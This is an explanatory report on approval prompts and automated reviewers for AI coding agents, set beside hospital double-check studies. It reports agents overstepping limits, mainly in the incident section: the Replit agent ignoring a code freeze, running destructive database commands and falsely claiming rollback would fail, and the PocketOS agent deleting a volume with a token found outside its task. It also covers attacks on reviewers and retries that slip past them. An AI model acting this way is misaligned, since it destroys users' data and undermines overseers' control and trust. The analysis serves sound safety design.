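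Nurses and other staff often skip much of the double check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which staff prepared and gave an opioid, participants completed a median of one of the check's seven steps. Just under half checked the dose, and each of the other steps was completed by fewer than 30%. On real wards, interruptions, heavy workloads and having no colleague free to help make a proper check less likely.

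### How far the hospital results apply to agents

The hospital studies measured different outcomes, so their percentages don't form a ranking.

| Second step | Type of evidence | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm identity | Randomised trial | 16% lower odds of a near miss | One click per session |
| Retype identity | Randomised trial | 40% lower odds of a near miss | 6.6 seconds per session |
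| Wait 2.5 seconds, then confirm | Before and after | 30% fewer wrong-patient orders | 1.5 hours per error prevented |
| Photograph in a banner | Comparison of four groups | Significantly fewer wrong-patient orders | Collecting photographs |
| Call the pharmacy | Randomised trial | 57% gave up the order, compared with 14% | Four treatment delays |
| Second nurse | Early comparison | 29% fewer errors | A second nurse's time |

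The best results for identity checks come from clinicians confirming their own orders. They usually knew which patient they meant, so a check that made them think about the patient's identity could reveal that the wrong record was open. An agent's supervisor confirms an order that the agent prepared, and may have no particular target in mind.

How much this matters depends on the instruction. A user who tells an agent to delete the volume "test-3" knows the correct target and could notice a different name, as the clinicians did. If the user only asks the agent to clear out old test volumes, the agent chooses the targets, and the user is closer to a nurse doing a primed check, for which the evidence is much weaker.

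The retract-and-reorder tool is also hard to apply to AI agents. A company could find some of its agents' errors by searching its logs for actions that someone reversed and then repeated on another target. But the tool works in hospitals because minutes or hours often pass between an order and the treatment, which gives the clinician time to cancel. An irreversible tool call takes effect at once, so the search would miss the errors that matter most.

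## Measurements from deployed coding agents

Companies that sell coding agents can record every approval prompt and the user's answer, whereas hospitals had to infer errors from their order records. Most published figures come from Anthropic, which also sells an automated replacement for the prompts. OpenAI has released some data, and independent researchers have surveyed developers and tested the automated reviewers.

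### How users answer approval prompts

In its manual mode, Claude Code requests approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected Claude Code's plans far more often, 39% of the time. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% doesn't show that they notice dangers.

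Most approval prompts concern harmless actions, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. The automated reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, approved 713 of 720 requests (99%) in a snapshot of the company's internal use. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a sign that the reviewer rarely gets in the way.

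Users' own accounts suggest a mixture of the two. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

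*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), and differences in how much they used agents didn't explain the gap.

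In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used code review records to follow 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. In the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests written by people did not rise. This pattern fits habituation, but the agents' code may also have improved, and the study did not measure its quality.

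### Standing permissions and disabled prompts

Many users avoid the prompts by creating rules that permit every command matching a pattern. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created such a rule for shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. An agent with free use of Python can delete files from inside a script, so allowing an interpreter is almost as broad as allowing any shell command.

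As worded, the 5% and 43% could be shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone with a rule had in effect stopped checking shell commands; otherwise, about half of them had.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority allowed every command that began with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks turned off.

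A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. German safety professionals estimated that people bypassed safeguards on a similar share of machines, 27%. The motive is similar too, since both guards and prompts slow down the work.

People tend to let the agent run more freely as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. Watching can work for a long series of edits, but not for a deletion that takes effect with a single request.

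*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 damage reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had switched off approval prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Some reports fell into both groups. The counts don't show how much riskier it is to work without prompts, because nobody knows how many sessions of each kind ended without damage.

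### One dangerous command among routine prompts

To measure how often people stop a dangerous command, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research company, to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no real effect.

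Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline matches the laboratory findings on habituation, although testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

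Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked only six that the reviewer allowed. The rest of the overlap follows from these figures:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, reducing the share that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%.

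The second step added so little partly because the testers caught few commands overall, and partly because they caught an even smaller share of those the reviewer missed. They blocked 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer also blocked, but only six of the 116 that it allowed, or 5.2%. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. In the two-step formula, the chance that the second step also fails when the first has failed was 110 ÷ 116, or 95%. Some commands were probably hard for both the reviewer and the testers to recognise.

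These testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects, because they had no data to lose. They also may not have known which files or servers mattered, whereas a developer would be more likely to recognise the name of the company's customer database in a delete command. Anthropic reports the testers' miss rate but not their false alarm rate, which is how often they refused harmless commands.

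People did much better in a preregistered experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

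| Who decided | Overreaching actions blocked | People who approved the deletion when asked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | about 60% | 12 of 34 |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the participant | about 54% | 16 of 44 |
| Rules the participant had set in advance | about 40% | 17 of 29 |

The prompts described each action in plain language, and the session was too short for much habituation. More than a third of the actions were overreaching, far more than in ordinary coding, so participants had more reason to look for them.

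The second row matters for any reviewer that hands difficult cases to a person. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

The rules did least well because participants set 114 of 140 to "ask" instead of "allow" or "never", and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The comparison is less certain because some participants joined this group after random assignment had ended.

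### How the automated reviewer decides

Anthropic's alternative to manual approval, "auto mode", became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made it the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan.

Auto mode lets many actions run without review: tools that only read, commands covered by the user's narrower standing permissions, and edits to files inside the project folder. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can review them through version control. Other shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the reviewer. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as free use of Python, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

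The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, a model answers only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. Actions it allows run immediately. If it flags an action, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before making a final decision. The second stage can therefore correct a false alarm, but it can't catch anything the first stage missed.

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders:

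| | False alarm rate, real tool calls | Miss rate, overeager actions | Miss rate, data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic accepts the extra misses because the second stage greatly reduces mistaken blocks. Suppose ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would stop about nine of them, along with about 850 harmless actions. The two stages together would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A developer might tolerate 40 mistaken blocks, but 850 would be a strong reason to switch the reviewer off.

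Anthropic also varied what the reviewer sees, which is normally only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Adding the agent's messages and tool results made the reviewer worse at spotting overeager actions. Removing the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the reviewer then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few facts from outside the conversation. The reviewer now receives the names of files with uncommitted changes before a Git command that could discard unsaved work, and whether the destination is public or private before the agent uploads code. Both facts come from the system the action would affect, so they can reveal that the agent is wrong about its target.

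When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This limit matters because each retry gives the agent another chance to get through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. Repeated attempts at the same action are probably not independent, so the true figure should be lower.

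An unattended agent has nobody to ask for approval, so the March version of Claude Code stopped when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, unattended runs with no chosen mode now start in manual mode and refuse any call that needs approval, unless a rule or another program allows it.

### What automated reviewers miss

The 17% miss rate corresponds to about nine of the 52 overeager actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's recorded history.

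OpenAI's Codex runs most commands in a sandbox and sends an automated reviewer only the requests to go outside it. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 needed review, and in manual mode each would have interrupted someone. The reviewer refused seven. The agent found another method in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections. These rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which comes from real actions. They warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security or protect against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary or do damage inside the sandbox.

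Independent tests have found much higher miss rates on harder tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 server management tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that 36.8% of all changes were edits to files in the project folder, which the reviewer did not check. The reviewer also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did check and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

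Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so 81% is not an estimate for ordinary work. Anthropic has also changed the reviewer since they ran the test in the spring. The gap in coverage is still instructive, because an agent that lacked the expected command sometimes got the same result by editing a file. Anthropic's reason for exempting such edits doesn't hold if the edit changes a live system.

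A reviewer can also read a command correctly and still not know what it does. Programmers use "make clean" to remove temporary files, but instructions stored in the project determine which files it deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one project where the command deletes only temporary files and another where the same command also deletes the source code and its history.

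They then built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool deleted or overwrote a file that it should have left alone. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. They ran auto mode with other companies' models instead of Anthropic's, so this result concerns its design more than the product customers use. Their own gate, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated container and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. It keeps the changes if the reviewer approves and restores the earlier state if not. When they used the same models but replaced Anthropic's reviewer with Caper, 6.9% of the tasks ended in harm.

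Caper can't undo anything outside the container, so it blocks network access during the trial run. For a command like the one that deleted PocketOS's volume, Caper could report that the agent had tried to contact the hosting company, but not what the company's servers would have deleted.

### Deliberate attacks on the reviewer

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the reviewer. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, then shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic and kept others back for a second test. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks Anthropic had never seen, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but began to miss about 2% of those it had caught.

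A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each. The last row gives the average for recent Claude models and the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Attacks that succeeded | Claude models | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| With the automated reviewer | 0% | 5.83% |
| With the checks off | 0.09% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without the reviewer, so the test provides little evidence of how much the reviewer adds for them. In Codex, the reviewer stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a newer version of its reviewer after the test.

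A result of zero applies only to the 72 scenarios in the set. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* relays a late-August report that an attack outside that set worked in most of a small number of attempts.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, had already asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that the reviewer is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the commands in the tester study. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that can do harm.

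### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in normal work, using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and that came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as the deletion of rows from a live database. Anthropic found a lower rate in auto mode at every level of severity it tested.

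The comparison has a selection problem, because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose 24 of 10,000 sessions in each mode cause serious harm, so the two modes are equally safe. If the safety systems flag 381 of the manual sessions and 1,000 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 24 ÷ 381 = 6.3% and 24 ÷ 1,000 = 2.4%. The published gap could therefore appear without any difference in safety. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish the share of all sessions in each mode that caused serious harm.

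Users also choose their mode. Someone who works on a live database has good reason to keep manual approval, and a mistake there is more likely to be serious. This choice would raise the figure for manual sessions even if approval prevented some of the harm. People may also choose auto mode for longer and more ambitious tasks, which would bias the comparison the other way.

### Which actions to leave to people

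Few of these sources defend a prompt before every command. Gomes and McPeak, who describe a similar reviewer for the coding tool Cursor, argue that repeated prompts lead people to stop reading them carefully. The sources disagree about whether people should still approve the few most serious actions.

In March, Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, it presented evidence that the automated reviewer outperforms people, but still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

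Some of Anthropic's customers already restrict auto mode for risky actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks every tool call by hand when a session can change live systems. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous commands, including those that delete a folder and everything in it. A manager at Garner Health has told auto mode's reviewer not to approve emails or messages to other people. Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, so they show that such restrictions are possible but not how well they work.

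Claude Code and Codex both let a person decide on some actions and the reviewer decide on others. Before the reviewer sees an action, Claude Code applies any rules that forbid it or require a prompt, so a team can send every volume deletion to a person and leave the rest to the reviewer. Codex still sends requests to operate other applications on the user's computer directly to the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

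In the survey of 203 developers, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Salerno and colleagues found that 23% would never let an agent delete files.

The tester study gives some reason to doubt that fewer prompts would be enough. Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much time to get used to the prompts. A person who sees only three prompts a day may still approve a dangerous command if the prompt shows a line of code and an "OK" button. Yan's participants, who read plain descriptions, blocked more than half of the overreaching actions. A developer who knows the system and has to enter the name of the right volume might do better, but none of these studies tested that.

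Resilient Cyber concludes that companies should add fixed limits on what an agent can reach, rather than rely mainly on people or models to notice a bad action. If the agent's token can't delete a production volume, the deletion fails even when both the reviewer and the user approve it.

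## Incidents in which the second step was missing or failed

In the best-documented agent incidents, the agent already had the access it needed to cause the damage, and the only safeguard was a written instruction. In three older cases that didn't involve agents, an emergency agency and a bank had a second step, but their staff completed it anyway.

### A code freeze at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a business software community, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and hosts software from plain-language requests. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing. According to SaaStr, the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. When some of its database queries returned no results, it ran destructive commands on a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar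 number of companies.

The development and live versions of the app shared a single database, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The agent therefore had direct access to the production database while it worked on the app, and didn't need to find a password or token.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

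Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a "planning-only" mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking live code. According to TechTarget, Masad also said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, which might explain its false statement about the rollback. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reported soon afterwards that the database separation was in beta and would reach all users within weeks.

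According to Replit's current documentation, a published app gets its own production database. This would have prevented the deletion, because the agent's commands would have reached only the development database. But publishing applies changes in tables and columns to the production database, so a column that the agent deletes during development could disappear from production at the next release. Someone still has to check those changes before publishing.

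### The PocketOS token

PocketOS lost its database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. The agent had found mismatched credentials in the staging environment and tried to fix them by deleting a volume. Crane writes that the agent found the token it used in a file unrelated to its task. Someone at PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes.

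Cursor's instructions to the model and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user requested them. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A person who saw a confirmation prompt would probably have refused the deletion, because nobody wanted to delete any volume.

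Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's powers could be limited. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers in practice. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced the broadest kind. Those limits control where a token works, and Crane also wants to limit what it can do there. With a token that could only manage domains, this deletion would have failed even if the agent had used it on production.

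Until Railway recovered the data, PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, the day after the deletion, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway now delays the deletion of backups, as well as deletions requested by programs. It said it would reconsider how customers create tokens. For agents, it recommends a connection that uses short-lived tokens, stores no tokens on disk and can access only the projects the user selects.

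Railway's own agent is supposed to hold every destructive operation until the user has reviewed it. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the customer johanstivenrengifo complained that this agent deleted a database and its disk after being asked to analyse a connection error. The disk held about 400 MB of backups. The customer later marked the complaint as solved. It is unclear whether the agent skipped the review or the customer approved the change without noticing the deletion.

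### A $300 gift that became $450,000

*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* is a first-hand account of a wrong payment by an agent, written by a developer under the name pashpashpash. In February 2026, the developer gave an agent running on OpenClaw a cryptocurrency wallet with $50,000 and permission to spend the money freely. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and sent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens, to its wallet.

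The agent had a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and giving it to people who begged for money online. One day its session crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded the 200-character limit. The developer started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent picked up the habit again but did not learn that it already owned 52 million tokens.

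When someone requested about $320 for an uncle's medical treatment, the agent took these steps:

1. It bought about $300 worth of the token.
2. It checked its balance, which was about 52 million tokens.
3. It treated the whole balance as the purchase it had just made.
4. It sent everything, worth roughly $450,000 at the market price.

The agent had sent about 1,500 times the intended amount. The developer does not report recovering the tokens, but the publicity increased trading, and fees from those trades brought more money into the wallet.

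OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts before shortening a long conversation, but the crash bypassed this step. The developer believed a newer version of OpenClaw had already fixed the original bug. However, saving facts more reliably would protect only those the agent chooses to save, and this agent had never written its balance to a file.

Asking the agent to confirm the transfer would not have stopped it, because the agent believed the figure was right. The wallet software could have checked the transfer against the purchase receipt. A limit of, say, $1,000 per transfer would also have worked, and the developer could have set it without foreseeing the crash.

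### Deletions outside the task

Several deletions in late 2026 followed narrow requests about files. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 4 November William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. He returned from lunch to find that Claude had deleted the autumn syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law.

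Baude restored everything from earlier versions that the file storage service Dropbox had kept. Neither the model nor the program that gave it access to the files is public, so the cause is uncertain. Permission to change only the old notes would have protected the other files whatever the cause.

In September, a developer told Claude Code, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from the original project. That is about 468 files a second, so someone who noticed after ten seconds would have lost more than 4,000. According to Cross, the deletion also removed the project's local Git history, which the developer could otherwise have used to restore committed files.

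SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, a Windows feature that makes one folder appear inside another. A command that seems to affect only a copy can follow a junction into the original. A confirmation prompt that named the copy would have looked correct, so a careful user might well have approved it. To prevent this, either the software must check each folder's real location before it deletes anything, or the agent must have no write access to the original.

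This account should carry less weight than the others because it rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Details are also scarce about a July incident in which Claude Opus 5 deleted a production database after mistaking it for a test one. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that backups restored only part of the data.

A user can sometimes interrupt a long series of deletions. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* reports that the director of alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab had to scramble to stop an agent from deleting her inbox. She called it a "rookie mistake".

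### A missile alert sent through a prompt

On 13 January 2018, phones and televisions across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. According to the Federal Communications Commission's investigation report, published that April, a supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced drill by telephone, posing as the US military. The supervisor's message included the word "exercise" several times, but also "This is not a drill".

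One officer later wrote in a statement that they had heard only the second phrase and believed the attack was real. The officer chose the template for a live missile alert from a menu, then clicked "yes" at the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?"

The officer was sure and meant to send exactly that alert, so a prompt naming it in large letters would not have helped either. But other officers on duty had recognised the drill, so requiring one of them to agree would probably have stopped the alert. The agency later required two officers to sign in and validate every alert and every test, and required that supervisors be given advance notice of drills.

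The agency cancelled the alert in the software five minutes after sending it. This stopped further transmissions but didn't remove the warning from people's phones or tell them it was false. The agency had no correction ready, and people didn't receive one until 38 minutes after the alert. A prepared correction would have shortened the panic but not prevented it.

### Three approvals for one payment

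Citibank handled loan payments for the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020, it meant to send Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them about $894 million of its own money, nearly all of the loan's outstanding principal. US judge Jesse Furman described the error in his February 2021 opinion on the resulting case.

To make the interest payment, the bank's staff had to enter it in the software as though Revlon were repaying the entire loan, then direct the principal to an internal account so that it didn't leave the bank. Directing it there meant filling in three fields, but the contractor who prepared the payment filled in only one. A second contractor reviewed the payment, and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. All three believed that one field was enough.

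Because they shared this misunderstanding, the second and third approvals added almost nothing.

The software also displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount or distinguish interest from principal. The staff expected $7.8 million to leave, so the warning seemed correct to them. A screen comparing the outgoing total of about $900 million with the interest due would have given them a reason to stop.

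Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders complied, but others kept about $500 million. Judge Furman ruled that they could keep it, and an appeals court reversed his decision in September 2022. Meanwhile, banks began adding clauses to loan contracts that require lenders to return mistaken payments, which makes such payments easier to reverse but doesn't prevent them.

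### A list of 711 warnings

Citigroup made another costly error on 2 May 2022, when a trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to a 2024 notice from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. This created an order for $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended size.

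A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss the whole list without reading the rest. A good second step should catch a slip like this, because the trader knew the intended amount and would probably have recognised $444 billion as wrong. Instead, the pop-up mixed the most important fact in with hundreds of less important ones.

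Citigroup's other controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell the shares in portions over the day. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the order after the program had sold about $1.4 billion. The gradual selling limited the damage, much as a staged software release would.

The FCA criticised the bank for having no hard block to reject the entire order. It also found that the bank's monitoring was too slow to escalate alerts about the trades. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks in the UK, fined Citigroup's London trading firm about £62 million in total.

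### Which properties would have helped

The table checks seven of these cases against the five interlock properties. "Yes" means a stronger form of the property would probably have prevented the loss, and "less" means it would have reduced the loss or did reduce it.

| Case | Order | Reset | Binding | Expiry | Feedback | Change most likely to have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | A separate production database |
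| PocketOS | No | No | Yes | Possibly | No | A token that can only manage domains |
| Token gift | No | No | Yes | No | Possibly | Matching the transfer to the purchase receipt |
| 48,218 files | No | Less | Yes | No | Less | No permission to write to the original |
| Hawaii | No | No | No | No | No | Approval by a second officer |
| Revlon | No | No | Yes | No | No | Comparing the total with the interest due |
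| Citigroup trade | No | Less | Yes | No | Less | A hard limit on the size of an order |

Binding would have helped most often, but only if the software had tied the action to something other than the request itself. In the Revlon case, the three approvals applied to the exact payment that left the bank, so the software needed to compare that payment with a separate record of the interest due. At PocketOS, binding the token to the job it was created for would have helped.

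Order would have helped at Replit if every change had to go through a development copy before it reached the live app.

Reset would have limited the two cases in which one decision led to many actions. If Claude Code had needed a new approval after every 100 deletions, the developer would have had many chances to notice the problem. But a person who expected the agent to delete files from a copy might have kept approving.

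At PocketOS, Railway accepted a long-lived token that someone had left on the disk. Expiry could have helped, depending on how old the token was when the agent found it. In the token gift, a purchase receipt would have been useful feedback only if the agent or the wallet software had used it before the transfer.

None of the five would have stopped the missile alert, because the officer meant to send it and sent it in the intended way. Only information the officer lacked could have prevented it, and the officers who had heard the word "exercise" had that information.

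### What incident reports leave out

These judgements about what would have worked are less certain than the table makes them look, because anyone who judges an incident afterwards knows exactly which error to block, as did the researchers who reviewed serious nail gun accidents. A $1,000 transfer limit is an obvious remedy for a $450,000 gift, but it would also have blocked legitimate $2,000 payments, and nobody knows how many of those the agent would have made.

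A second step that works is rarely reported. If a supervisor refuses to let an agent delete a production database, there is no outage. Automated reviewers also block dangerous actions every day without anyone outside the company hearing about it. A collection of incidents therefore consists almost entirely of failures, even if the safeguards usually work.

Cyera, which sells data security software, lists 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents caused damage without an attacker. As with the damage reports from coding agents, nobody has counted the safe actions, so the list can't show whether confirmation prompts reduce damage. Suppose 100 of the cases had happened without a prompt and 88 with one. If agents had performed a million deletions without a prompt and 100,000 with one, the rate of damage would be almost nine times as high with the prompt. If the numbers of deletions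 were reversed, the rate would be about 11 times as high without it.

In October 2026, sources told the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a television show, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the broadcaster's programme director blamed human error and denied that an agent had acted independently. She said the main problem was a backup that hadn't worked. The producers still had the raw footage and could edit the season again, but a working backup would have made that unnecessary, whether a person or an agent deleted the files.

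The first explanation of an incident can be wrong even when the facts seem simple. Officials in Hawaii initially said that an employee had pushed the wrong button, which would have been a slip, but the officer's later statement described a mistake. A clearer menu might have prevented a slip, but it would not have prevented the mistake the officer described.

An agent's own explanation is weak evidence too. The PocketOS agent wrote its account after Crane asked why it deleted the database, and a model can produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason guided the action. Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could restore the data, which is much easier to check. Logs of the requests and the servers' responses are more reliable evidence of what an agent did, but they don't establish its reasons.
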